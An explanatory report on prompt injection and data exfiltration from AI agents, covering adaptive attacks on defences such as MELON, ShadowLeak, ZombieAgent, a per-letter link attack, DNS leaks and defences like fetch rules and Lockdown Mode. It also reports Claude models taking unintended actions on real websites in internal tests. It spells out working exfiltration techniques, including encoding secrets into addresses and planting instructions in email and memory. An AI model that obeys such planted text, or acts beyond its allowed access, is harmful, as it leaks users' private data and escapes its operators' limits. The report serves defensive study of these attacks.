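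All the attacks repeated the same loop: write a text, try it on the defended system, score how close it came to succeeding, and use the best attempts to write the next one. The researchers did this in four ways. The first used the model's internal calculations to choose which words to swap. The second trained a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for those that worked. The third, used for the AgentDojo tests, kept a pool of promising texts and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite them, with up to 800 tries per case. The fourth was a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

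The defence MELON runs the model twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the model makes the same tool call both times, the call is treated as the result of planted text. The automated search succeeded in 76% of cases without a description of MELON. When the researchers gave it one, it wrote texts that asked for the harmful action only when the model was not summarising, and its success rate rose to 95%.

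People did even better than the automated search. In the 29 cases that both the contest and the search covered, at least one participant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

A defence can make an attacker work harder and still count as broken. A success rate of 95% here means that the search eventually found a working text in 95% of cases, although most individual attempts failed. In the contest, MELON lowered the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4% for one Gemini model, but the share rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.4%, for one setting of GPT-5.

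How much this extra work matters depends on whether the attacker can practise. Supplier C could subscribe to the same assistant the café owner uses, try 800 versions of the paragraph on a test page, and put only the best one on its real website, where the owner's assistant would read it. This would be harder for C than for Nasr and colleagues, because their search used each filter's confidence score, which customers do not normally see, and because a vendor might notice hundreds of attacks from one account.

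Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of the twelve defences because planted text cannot change a plan made before the model reads it, so the attack was certain to fail in most of their test cases. They added that such designs suit only some tasks, and recommended testing them on tasks where the next step depends on what the agent reads. Five of the paper's fourteen authors had also worked on CaMeL. The results count against defences that rely on the model or a filter to resist hostile text, and leave designs like CaMeL untested. Narisetty and colleagues later ran a small adaptive test on Progent.

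### Filters that recognise attacks

Three of the four filters are small language models trained on harmless text and known attacks. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. A filter of this kind is easy to add because the main model doesn't have to change, but attackers can fool it just as they can fool the main model.

Many of the texts that got past the filters looked like routine office instructions. One note claimed that, under a new company policy, anyone who reschedules a meeting must also delete a certain tracking file. Real companies have rules like that, so a filter cannot determine from the note alone whether the policy exists.

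A stricter filter would catch more of these texts but also block more harmless ones. Protect AI's filter and PIGuard each already reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. PromptGuard lowered it only to 72% but stopped just 6% of the adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against crude attacks.

OpenAI reached a similar view from attacks on ChatGPT. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble the scams that people fall for. One that outside researchers reported in 2025 was a friendly email about restructuring paperwork, and it worked in half of the tests. OpenAI writes that filters do not usually catch such attacks, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. It compares an agent to a customer service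 worker who can give refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to lie, so it limits how much the worker can refund.

### How the risk grows with repeated attempts

Success rates for a single attempt are a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who can try again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from November 2025 for Anthropic's best model at the time. Attackers succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Against rival models, their success rate was as high as 92%.

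These results come from the security firm Gray Swan's benchmark of tool use, though Narisetty and colleagues describe them as coding results. The benchmark's attacks were chosen from a public contest because they had worked on several models, so a typical attacker's first attempt would probably succeed less than 4.7% of the time.

If each attempt succeeded independently with the same probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 4.7%, this gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The real figures are lower for ten attempts and much lower for a hundred.

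| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| Equal, independent chances | 4.7% | 38% | 99% |
| 63% of cases at 7.5% per attempt, the rest at zero | 4.7% | 34% | 63% |

The last row shows one simple explanation that fits the figures almost exactly, in which the model gives way fairly easily in some cases and resists everything in the collection in others. Other mixtures would fit too, but the cases cannot all have been equally hard. A company therefore can't learn much about its own product from an average, because its tasks may mostly be ones where the model gives way fairly easily.

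Attempts may also fail together because they are similar. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimates this effect for a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters. At least one of ten attempts would succeed over 99% of the time if the attempts were independent, and 93.6% of the time if the attacker sent the same text each time. A warning in the model's instructions lowered the ten-attempt figure only from 99.8% to 99.5%.

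Attacks might still succeed in the 37% of cases where Opus 4.5 resisted them, because Anthropic expects attackers to do better when they have time to work on a model's particular weaknesses. To test coding, Anthropic used a Gray Swan program that refines its attacks as it goes. With extended reasoning, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.3% of cases after one attempt and 10.0% after 200. Without it, the figures were 0.7% and 17.5%. For the older Sonnet 4.5, the figures after 200 attempts were 70.0% with extended reasoning and 87.5% without.

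Anthropic ran the same program against agents that operate a computer through its screen. With extended reasoning, Opus 4.5 resisted every attack. Without it, the program succeeded in 28.6% of cases after 200 attempts, and in 14.3% when Anthropic added extra safeguards. The 200-attempt figures in this test are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that there were only 14 cases. If so, the program succeeded in four cases without the safeguards and two with them.

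### Figures from 2026

No later figure is directly comparable to the 63.0%. TechFeed reports that Anthropic stopped using the old benchmark because its models had nearly reached the best possible score. The replacement, developed with Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes, has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Anthropic reports its results for 15 attempts instead of 100.

Besides the 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 mentioned earlier, Schneier on Security gives 2.6% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 5.9% for its Sonnet 5. It gives 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company. In a later system card, Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on the same test.

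These large improvements were measured on previously collected attacks. Results against attackers who adapt are more mixed. SuperAlign quotes figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. The coding agent resisted all 200 attempts. Attacks on the agent that operates a computer through its screen succeeded in 17.8% of cases after one attempt and 78.6% after 200 (57.1% with safeguards). This is far worse than Opus 4.5's result, but the test may have been harder. Anthropic had announced that it would build stronger attacks for it because Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning had resisted all the existing ones.

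Other companies have published less about repeated attempts. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 did not show how the model performed under sustained attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later added prompt injection results for GPT-5.6. The model rarely failed against attacks through the chat, but did so more often when they came through tools and outside content.

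The public contest mentioned earlier, with 272,000 attempts, is the best evidence of what many people can do together. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that the success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants were not running out of attacks that worked.

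The contest also supports the idea that some cases are much harder than others. In about 12,000 attempts, participants beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. They beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

An attacker can reuse much of this work. Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81% of the time on the other models in the contest, but attacks developed on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models after small changes.

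Participants could read the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew exactly which tool call to cause, advantages a real attacker seldom has. But the rules also made attacks harder, because participants usually had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing the attack. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that better training is not enough and that the surrounding system must limit what an agent can do.

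### How to test an output channel

Tests of this kind measure how often a model is fooled. A designer who assumes the model will be fooled needs to know what can leave the system afterwards. For the café owner's assistant, a test of this could go as follows.

1. List every route out. Besides email and fetched addresses, the list should include images and links in replies, search queries, shared files, link previews in messaging apps and approved sites that pass requests on. It should also include DNS, the system that computers use to look up the network address behind a site's name. The name in such a lookup can carry data, just as a web address can.
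2. Plant a harmless marker in place of the secret, such as an invented quote from supplier A with a random reference number. Use a different marker for each route, so that a marker found outside reveals how it got there. If a filter looks for a certain kind of data, the marker has to resemble it.
3. Assume that the model obeys the attacker. Use a model that refuses nothing, or a script that makes the hostile tool calls itself. With an ordinary model, a refusal can hide an open route.
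4. Watch for the marker outside the system, on a web server and a DNS server that the tester controls. The agent's own log is not enough, because the owner's browser or a preview service may send the request. Keep watching after the task ends, since an image in an email may load only when someone opens it. Run the test once with the protections off, too. If the marker does not arrive even then, the test is faulty.
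5. Measure how much escapes. A route that carries a whole mailbox in one reply is more urgent than one that carries a letter at a time, but a short password can leave through either. Side channels belong here as well, such as whether a request arrives at all.
6. Repeat the whole test after each repair, with variations. Microsoft's repair after EchoLeak did not prevent SearchLeak.

The test covers only the routes that somebody thought to list, so it can prove that a route is open but not that every route is closed.

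### Red Hat's obedient model

In May 2026 Roy Belio of Red Hat, which sells software for running programs on company servers, published a test that follows much of this procedure. Belio tested the agent OpenClaw on Red Hat's platform, but first had trouble finding a model that would comply with the attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused every attack, so they would have made even an unprotected platform look safe. An open model, Qwen3-80B, complied with 83% of one group of prompts, which was still too few for the test.

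Belio settled on a version of Qwen3.5 from which someone had removed the capacity to refuse. The removal method compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, finds the pattern that goes with refusing, and edits the model so that it can no longer produce that pattern. This model followed every instruction. When a command failed, it looked for another way to do the same thing.

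Belio sent it 91 hostile prompts under each of three set-ups:

| Type of attack | No controls | Separate container and network rule | Filter added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing passwords and keys | 50–67% | 0% | 0% |
| Taking over the server cluster | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Hiding instructions in an encoding | 56% | 11% | 0% |
| Misusing tools | 17–40% | 20–38% | 17–50% |
| Planting false memories | 25–67% | 17–25% | 33–50% |

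In the first set-up, the agent's commands ran in the same place as its passwords and keys. The second set-up ran them in a separate container, an isolated part of the server with no passwords or keys. Credential theft fell to zero because the obedient model had none to find there.

Data could still leave the container. Belio had meant to allow only DNS lookups through the cluster's own server, but the network rule allowed lookups to any server. Belio encoded the contents of a system file in domain names and sent lookups for them to a public DNS server, which answered. The zero in the table therefore depended on keeping secrets out of the container. An agent that has to work with the café owner's quotes could have leaked them this way.

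Belio tried to fix this by allowing only the virtual address of the cluster's DNS service. The rule never matched, because the platform replaces that address with a real one before it checks the rule. A rule that identified the DNS servers by their labels worked.

Even the working rule may let data leak through DNS lookups. A company's DNS server normally forwards lookups of names it does not know, and they reach the server responsible for that name. An attacker who owns a domain can run the server for it and read the lookups. To close this route, the cluster's DNS server would also have to refuse lookups of unapproved outside names. Belio does not report testing this.

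The filter in the third set-up was Protect AI's, one of those Nasr and colleagues had beaten. It stopped the encoded instructions but let through a plainly worded request to read a system file and send it to an outside server. The filter had learned to recognise attempts to override a model's instructions, and this request contained none.

None of the controls reliably stopped the agent from writing false memories that could influence later sessions, because the agent is supposed to write to its own memory. The apparent rise after Belio added the filter is weak evidence of a real increase, because each of the 15 kinds of attack had only about six prompts.

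### OpenAI's trained attacker

OpenAI tests the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas by looking for texts that fool the agent's model. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a language model that the company trained with reinforcement learning to write such texts.

Before the attacker commits to a text, it can test the text in a simulator, which shows how the browser agent would respond, including the agent's reasoning. The attacker can revise the text and test it again several times. OpenAI then trains the browser agent to resist the attacks that worked and uses them to improve its other safeguards. Because OpenAI does not reveal the agent's reasoning to outsiders, it hopes to find new attacks before outside attackers do.

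The attacker found methods that had not appeared in OpenAI's tests by people or in outside reports. Some led the agent through dozens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

OpenAI released a retrained agent to all Atlas users, but gave no success rates from before or after the training. The company considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and advises users to stay logged out of websites when the task allows it.

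The two kinds of test lead to different repairs. Retraining the model would not have closed the DNS route that Belio found. The resignation letter went from the user's own mailbox to a real colleague, so Belio's network rule would not have stopped it.

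## 2025 to 2026: fetch tools that may open only addresses they did not compose

An assistant has to send requests to read the live web, so its designers cannot simply block them. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic limited their fetch tools to addresses that the model had not composed itself.

### What a request for a page gives away

A request that only reads can still carry data out in its address, as in the image leaks of 2023. The part after the server's name normally identifies a page, but the server's owner decides what it means. An attacker's server can accept any text there, record it and return the same page every time. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation notes that a website's owner may keep whatever an address contained, even if the customer has arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing.

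A hijacked model can leak a secret by opening an address it composed to contain the secret, or by choosing among addresses the attacker prepared so that the choice reveals the secret. The first rules dealt only with addresses the model composed.

### ShadowLeak: private details inside the address

Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that reads sources for 5 to 30 minutes and then writes a report. Users can connect it to their Gmail account. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a test in which the inbox held a genuine message with an employee's name and home address, and an email from the attacker. When the user asked for research on the day's emails, the agent read both and then opened a web address that pointed to the attacker's server and contained the employee's details, without anything appearing on the user's screen.

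Radware, a security company, needed several attempts to achieve this. The agent refused plain instructions to send the details out. More persuasive wording sometimes got it to make the request, but often without the details. The attack became reliable once the email told the model to encode the details before adding them to the address. According to Radware, this worked because the software carrying out the request then received only a harmless-looking string.

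Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests of the email about restructuring paperwork, while OpenAI reports 50%. Radware wrote several versions of the email, so the two companies may have tested different ones.

Because the request came from OpenAI's own servers, a rule in the user's browser could not block it, and monitoring software on an employer's network could not see it. ChatGPT already had the url_safe check for images in its replies, but Radware found no comparable limit on the pages Deep Research could open.

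Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, OpenAI fixed it in early August, and Radware made it public on 18 September. OpenAI's new rule allowed ChatGPT to open an address only exactly as it had received it, so the café owner's assistant could no longer attach A's and B's quotes to an address on C's website.

### ZombieAgent: one prepared address per character

Eight days after publishing ShadowLeak, Radware reported a way around the new rule. In *ZombieAgent*, the attacker's email contains a list of prewritten addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. ChatGPT spells out the secret by opening the matching addresses in order. The rule did not block this because ChatGPT opened every address exactly as it appeared in the email. Rehberger had used the same method with pictures in 2023.

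Radware prepared a separate address for each character at each position, so an "a" in first place had a different address from an "a" in second place. A ten-character secret then needs 360 prepared addresses instead of 36, but the attacker can reconstruct it even if the requests arrive out of order, and the model never has to open the same address twice.

The flaw could also persist beyond a single conversation. ChatGPT's memory stores notes about the user between chats. OpenAI had barred ChatGPT from opening an attacker's addresses if they came from memory, and from using memory in a chat that had already used a connected service such as Gmail. But ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use Gmail afterwards. A file that the user shared could therefore add an instruction to memory to read a certain email before each reply. The addresses were in the email, so the ban on addresses from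 memory did not apply, and every later conversation could leak. An attacker can easily evade a rule based on an address's source if they can direct the model to a permitted source.

OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, nearly twelve weeks after the report. Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* says OpenAI's fix stopped ChatGPT from freely opening links found in emails unless the links appeared in a well-known public index.

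### OpenAI's index of public addresses

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (28 January 2026) explains the general form of this rule. The rule relies on a crawler, a program that discovers pages on the public web much as a search engine does and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. The crawler records the addresses it finds in an index, and ChatGPT's software loads a page or an image automatically only if its exact address is in that index. Otherwise the software either tells the agent to try another website or asks the user.

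An address with A's and B's quotes attached would almost certainly fail this check, because it could be in the index only if someone had already published it, and the crawler cannot have obtained the quotes from the owner's conversation. The check therefore does not require judging whether C's website is reputable or whether "880" is private.

OpenAI decided against relying on a list of trusted websites, partly because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, much as Teams and Bing forwarded requests in EchoLeak and SearchLeak. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings.

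The new rule still produces some warnings. The dialog shows the address with a notice that the link is unverified and may share information from the conversation, and the user can copy or open the link. A user might recognise two quotes in plain text, but encoded data, as in ShadowLeak, would be much harder to recognise because many legitimate sites also put long codes in their addresses.

OpenAI calls this mechanism Safe Url. It also applies it to searches and page visits in Deep Research, and to page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser. As far as Rehberger can tell, an address the user types counts as safe for the rest of the chat.

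OpenAI promises only that the agent will not "quietly" leak a user's data through the address itself. The page may still contain false information or hostile instructions, and a user who proceeds despite the warning can still send the data out.

The promise also does not cover what an attacker learns from the choice of address. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI acknowledges in its technical paper on the rule that an attacker can still leak text by using one address per letter if all the addresses are in the index. Anyone with a larger website or blog probably has 36 indexed pages, enough for every letter and digit. The attacker only has to specify in the planted text which page stands for which character, and with thousands of pages could assign them to longer pieces of text. Rehberger still considers the rule a significant improvement because it makes attacks more complicated. He also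 worries that some developers at OpenAI may not know about the check and leave it out of their products, as happened with url_safe in the phone and Mac apps.

### Anthropic's web_fetch

Anthropic had released a tool with a similar restriction on 10 September 2025, a week before Radware published ShadowLeak. The tool, web_fetch, lets developers who build on Claude give it access to web pages. It opens an address only if the address has already appeared in one of these places:

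- a message from the user,
- the result of a tool that the developer runs, or
- the result of an earlier web search or page fetch.

Claude's fetch tool refuses to open an address that appears only in Claude's own output. Willison (2025) tried to make the consumer version of Claude send out data in an address the model had composed, and the tool blocked the request.

Willison considered this the most valuable part of the design but saw weaknesses in the list of permitted sources. Developers often paste emails or documents into the "user message", which can then contain an attacker's address. The results of a developer's own tools can also contain untrusted text. Willison preferred an optional setting that limits the tool to certain domains, though he noted that it is hard to find domains that nobody can use to collect data.

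Anthropic acknowledged a "residual risk" in its documentation and advised developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data. Developers worried about leaks could turn the tool off, limit it to known domains or cap the number of fetches, which was unlimited by default.

### Ayush Paul's coffee shop

The third item on Anthropic's list included links on pages that the tool had already fetched. In July 2026 Ayush Paul showed how to use such links to steal data from the consumer version of Claude, which remembers details from earlier chats. Paul built a website for an invented coffee shop. According to Willison (2026), the site showed its hostile text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a user who checked the site in a browser would not have seen the text. It said that Claude had to identify its user by browsing the site's profiles letter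 by letter.

The first page linked to one page for each letter. If Claude chose "d", the next page offered links ending in "da", "db", "dc" and so on. Paul's server prepared the next set of links after each choice, so Claude never composed an address. The last address contained the whole name, so Paul could read it from a single request.

Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. The blogger dyb adds in *The Read-Only Lie* that Paul had never told Claude the city, and that Claude had worked it out from the name of a school hackathon. Deleting the city from Claude's memory would not have protected it if the hackathon's name had remained there.

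Anthropic paid no bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally. It stopped web_fetch from following links on fetched pages, which closed this route.

OpenAI's index would probably have stopped this attack too. Each page had 27 links, one for each letter and one for the hyphen, so the links could form about 206 trillion ten-character addresses, and a crawler could have recorded only a tiny share of them. But the index would allow a flat set of 36 pages that the attacker had published beforehand. Claude could no longer follow the links to those pages, though an attacker might still get it to find them through web search, since search results remained a permitted source.

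### Developers can still allow the links

Despite Anthropic's change to the consumer product, a later edition of its developer documentation, *Web fetch 工具*, still lists earlier fetched pages as a permitted source of addresses by default. Developers can now turn off each source separately, so they can accept addresses from searches but not from fetched pages.

The documentation also warns that a composed address can get past the rule. If a developer gives Claude a tool that runs code, Claude can write code that prints an address containing private data. The address then appears in the tool's result, so web_fetch will open it. An error message that quotes Claude's text can have the same effect. Developers can prevent this by excluding such tools, but by default web_fetch accepts addresses from the results of every tool they run.

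web_fetch now also refuses addresses that seem to contain a password or an access key, unless that key appeared in the user's message or the operator's instructions. This protects secrets with a recognisable form, but would not protect a supplier's quote.

Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents on its own servers, did not get the address rule until 7 October 2026, three months after Paul's disclosure (Anthropic, *Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). This version rejects addresses that appear only in the output of tools that run code, so an agent cannot make an address acceptable by printing it. It accepts links on pages that the agent fetched earlier. Later that month Anthropic let administrators turn off web fetching for their whole organisation or restrict it to certain domains. In Managed Agents, an address reached through a redirect must also pass the domain check.

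### How much a choice can carry

A choice among *N* equally likely options carries log₂(*N*) bits of information. Choosing one of 36 addresses carries about 5.2 bits, enough to encode exactly one letter or digit. Sending a 20-letter name takes 20 requests, which together can carry about 103 bits.

A model that can compose addresses can leak data much faster. The web_fetch tool accepts addresses of up to 250 characters. If 200 of those characters can hold data and each is a letter or digit, a single request carries about 1,034 bits, 200 times as much as a choice among 36 addresses. Banning composed addresses therefore makes it impractical to steal something as large as a whole mailbox, but a name or a password can still get out.

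An attacker who prepares more pages needs fewer requests:

| What each page stands for | Pages needed | Bits per request | Requests for a 20-character name |
|---|---|---|---|
| One character | 36 | 5.2 | 20 |
| Two characters | 1,296 | 10.3 | 10 |
| Three characters | 46,656 | 15.5 | 7 |

The attacker also needs fewer requests if the secret has fewer possible values. Identifying which of a company's 500 employees is using the assistant takes about 9 bits, so two requests, each to one of 36 pages, are enough.

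C could easily steal the café owner's quotes this way. If each quote is a whole number of pounds below 1,000, C could assign one page of a large online catalogue to each possible amount. The assistant would reveal A's quote by opening the page assigned to that amount, and would reveal B's in the same way. Both visits would look like ordinary visits to a supplier's website.

This also limits what a cap on requests can achieve. The owner's comparison needs at least three fetches, one for each supplier. Even a cap of five leaves two spare fetches, which are enough to reveal both quotes to the nearest pound.

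### Caching and barring repeat visits

Rehberger proposes two ways to make the letter method harder. The fetch tool could keep a copy of each page for a few minutes and reuse it for repeat requests, or it could refuse to open the same address twice in one session. Either way, repeated letters would be missing from the attacker's log, as they could be in the 2023 picture attack.

If no address can be opened twice, the model has 36 choices for the first request, 35 for the second, and so on. The order in which it opens all 36 can carry at most log₂(36!) bits, or about 138. Without this limit, an attacker could keep repeating letters until the session ended.

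138 bits is still more than a 20-letter name requires. Most names repeat a letter, so the model could not simply spell the name, but it could convert the name into an order in which to open the pages. In principle, opening 23 different pages in the right order would be enough. The conversion involves arithmetic with very large numbers, which is easy for a model that can run code.

The attacker learns less if the requests arrive out of order, because the log then shows only which of the 36 pages the model opened. That set carries at most 36 bits, which is enough for a ten-digit phone number.

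These limits apply only while the attacker has 36 pages. Radware's version uses a separate address for each character in each position. It needs 720 pages for a 20-character name, but it never repeats a visit and works even when the requests arrive out of order. Paul's nested links do not repeat an address either. Caching and a ban on repeat visits therefore help mostly when combined with an index like OpenAI's, which would rule out the nested links and require the attacker to have all 720 pages indexed in advance. A supplier with a large catalogue might already have that many.

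Anthropic already used caching in 2025, but to make fetching faster rather than to stop leaks. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025) reports that the fetch tool in Anthropic's coding agent cached pages for 15 minutes. The web_fetch tool for developers also uses stored copies by default, but developers can turn this off.

### What the rules cost

Each of these rules also blocks some honest requests:

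| Rule | What suffers |
|---|---|
| No altered addresses | Filling in a search or a filter through the address |
| Only addresses in a public index | New pages, private links and pages generated for one visitor |
| No links from fetched pages | Manuals, catalogues and articles spread over several pages |
| Cached copies | Prices, stock levels and recently corrected pages |
| No repeat visits | Checking whether a page has changed |

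Cached copies of web pages can cause errors that are hard to notice. Classmethod's *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* describes a question about size limits in the messaging app Slack. Claude answered 101 rows and 10,000 characters and insisted that these figures came from Slack's official page, which actually listed 201 rows and 20,000 characters. The answer linked to the right page, but the tool had most likely used an old copy from its cache. Switching to another Claude model did not help.

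The ban on links from fetched pages probably hinders research the most, because people usually explore a website by following links. As a compromise, dyb suggests letting the tool follow links only on domains the user has named in the conversation. This would have stopped Paul's attack if Claude had come across the coffee shop on its own. It would not protect the café owner, who has to name C's website to get a comparison.

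dyb also suggests watching for the pattern of Paul's attack, a quick series of requests to one site in which each address is one character longer than the last. Numbered pages in a manual can look similar, so the detector would need several signals at once. It would also miss an attacker who used product pages, since their addresses follow no such pattern.

The mid-session switch that Meta's rule allows would avoid the problem for some tasks. The café owner's assistant could fetch all three suppliers' pages, lose access to the web, and only then open the mailbox. Its memory of earlier chats would also have to stay closed until web access ended, since Paul's website extracted information from such a memory. But after reading an email, the assistant could no longer go to the web to follow up on it. If B had written that its new prices were on its website, the owner would have to start a second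 session with that address.

For users who would accept larger losses of this kind, OpenAI offers Lockdown Mode.

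## 2026: reading from stored copies instead of the live web

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads copies of web pages that a crawler collected earlier. When the model requests an address, the browsing tool looks it up among the stored copies without contacting the website, so the model's choice of page reveals nothing to the site's owner. This is stricter than OpenAI's index of public addresses, which limits the pages ChatGPT may open, but opening one still sends a request to the website.

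The protection fails if the tool falls back on the live web when a page is missing. A hijacked model could then ask for an address containing the rival quotes. That page would certainly not be in the store, so the tool would send the request to the live web. According to OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, ChatGPT can't retrieve a page that isn't in the store, and the user has to upload or paste in the material.

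Search queries can carry data too. WebGPT sent its queries to Microsoft's Bing, whereas stored-copy search uses OpenAI's own index. This is meant to keep queries away from outside search companies, though whether it does depends partly on how an organisation has set up its account.

An attacker might still be able to leak data to a website this way, though very slowly and unreliably. OpenAI lists a page's popularity among the factors that affect when it refreshes a copy. If requests from ChatGPT count towards popularity, many requests for one page could bring the crawler back sooner, and the site's owner would see that visit.

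### The supplier comparison with live and stored pages

Suppose the café owner uploads A's and B's quotes as files and asks for a comparison with C's website. C has planted its paragraph there and, as before, has one catalogue page for each possible amount. A's quote is £880.

| | Live read-only fetcher | Stored copies |
|---|---|---|
| The model opens C's price page | C's server logs the visit and chooses what to return | The store returns a copy, perhaps from last week |
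| The model obeys the paragraph and asks for catalogue page 880 | C's server logs a request for page 880 | The store returns a copy or reports that it has none |
| What C learns | A quoted £880 | Nothing |
| What the owner receives | A table that may contain a false price for C | The same |

A live server can also adapt its attack during the session. Paul's coffee shop showed its hostile text only to Claude, and in the Reprompt attack on Copilot, each page the server returned could contain the next request. A stored page stays the same whatever the model does. C could still show the crawler a different page from the one people see, but it would have to write that page in advance and could not tell from its server log whether the attack had worked.

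A tool that reads only from a store also cannot change anything on a website. In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations because Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, such as submitting forms and running commands on a university's server. The suspension was to last until Anthropic could confirm that its safeguards were reliable (Search Engine Journal, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

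### Missing and outdated pages

Many pages never enter the store because some websites block crawlers, and some pages require a login or depend on scripts that run in the visitor's browser. OpenAI also expects some new and rarely visited pages to be missing, so the store may well lack a small local coffee supplier's website.

OpenAI does not guarantee when it will refresh any particular page, and ChatGPT can't always show the user how old a copy is. If C raised its price last week, the owner may get a table with the old price and no date beside it. OpenAI advises against stored copies for work that needs current information or proof of what a page showed at a certain time.

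If a stranger planted the hostile paragraph in a customer review and C has since deleted it, the stored copy may still contain it, though a copy made before the attack would not. OpenAI warns that stored pages can contain malicious instructions and false information, and the model reads them as it would a live page.

### What Lockdown Mode turns off

OpenAI announced the setting on 13 February 2026 for organisations on its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. It extended it to personal accounts and to businesses that manage their own subscriptions on 4 June, according to an update to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI designed the setting for people such as executives and security teams, and says most users do not need it.

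OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the current help page, lists these restrictions:

- Web browsing uses stored pages only.
- ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary replies or retrieve them from the web. Users can still upload images and generate new ones.
- Deep Research and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out longer tasks by itself, are off.
- Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing window, cannot use the network, and the user cannot approve an exception.
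- ChatGPT cannot download files for data analysis, but it can work with files that the user uploads.

The restriction on images covers the route that Samoilenko and Rehberger found in 2023, and ShadowLeak depended on Deep Research. Willison (2026) welcomed the setting because its restrictions are deterministic and don't depend on the judgment of an AI system, which an attacker could fool. He also pointed out that the setting's existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker.

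Users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat by clicking a label. A hijacked model could try to persuade them to do so, for example by writing that a comparison is incomplete without live prices. Lockdown Mode also leaves ChatGPT's memory on. ZombieAgent showed that a planted instruction can persist in memory, so one saved during a locked chat might take effect in a later chat where the user has turned Lockdown Mode off. OpenAI does not guarantee that data cannot leak, and lists connected apps and unforeseen combinations of features among the remaining risks.

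### Connected apps as exits

On personal and self-managed business accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and app actions that would change something, where these conflict with its protections. In larger organisations, an administrator chooses which apps, and which actions within them, people in Lockdown Mode may use.

OpenAI ranks these choices by the risk of a leak:

| Risk | Action |
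|---|---|
| High | Reading or writing through an app that the organisation does not trust |
| High | Writing through a trusted app when an outsider might see the result |
| Medium | Writing through a trusted app when only trusted people can see the result |
| Medium | Reading through a trusted app |
| Medium | Searching an index of the organisation's data that an administrator maintains |

OpenAI has no low-risk category for app actions. It considers reading through a trusted app less risky than writing, because reading leaves nothing behind for an attacker to see, but the private data the app returns can still be stolen. Even reading is dangerous with an untrusted app, because each request goes to the app's operator and can contain private data.

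Under such rules, searching the mailbox would be a medium risk for the café's assistant. Sending email would be high-risk because a message can go to anyone, so the administrator should leave sending disabled. The owner would then have to email the table to Dana by hand.

It can be hard to tell who will see the result of an action. Copilot Cowork leaked files through images in messages that went only to the user, though such messages seem to belong in the medium category. For larger organisations, the strength of Lockdown Mode therefore depends on how well an administrator understands each app.

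### Separate settings for search and network access

Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has its own settings. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's web search can be "cached", "live" or "disabled". The default, "cached", returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains, but OpenAI still tells users to treat those results as untrusted.

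A separate setting, off by default, controls whether the commands that Codex runs may use the network. It has to be separate from the search setting because a coding agent can write a program that contacts a server directly. If a developer allows network access, stored search results no longer prevent a leak. Giving Codex full access to the computer also changes the search default from stored to live.

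*Indexed Web Search* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a later, fourth setting called "indexed", which searches the live web but opens only pages that OpenAI's server approves.

OpenAI (2026) restricts its staff's Codex to stored search results. It also lets commands contact certain domains without approval, requires approval for unfamiliar ones, and blocks Pastebin, a site where anyone can publish text.

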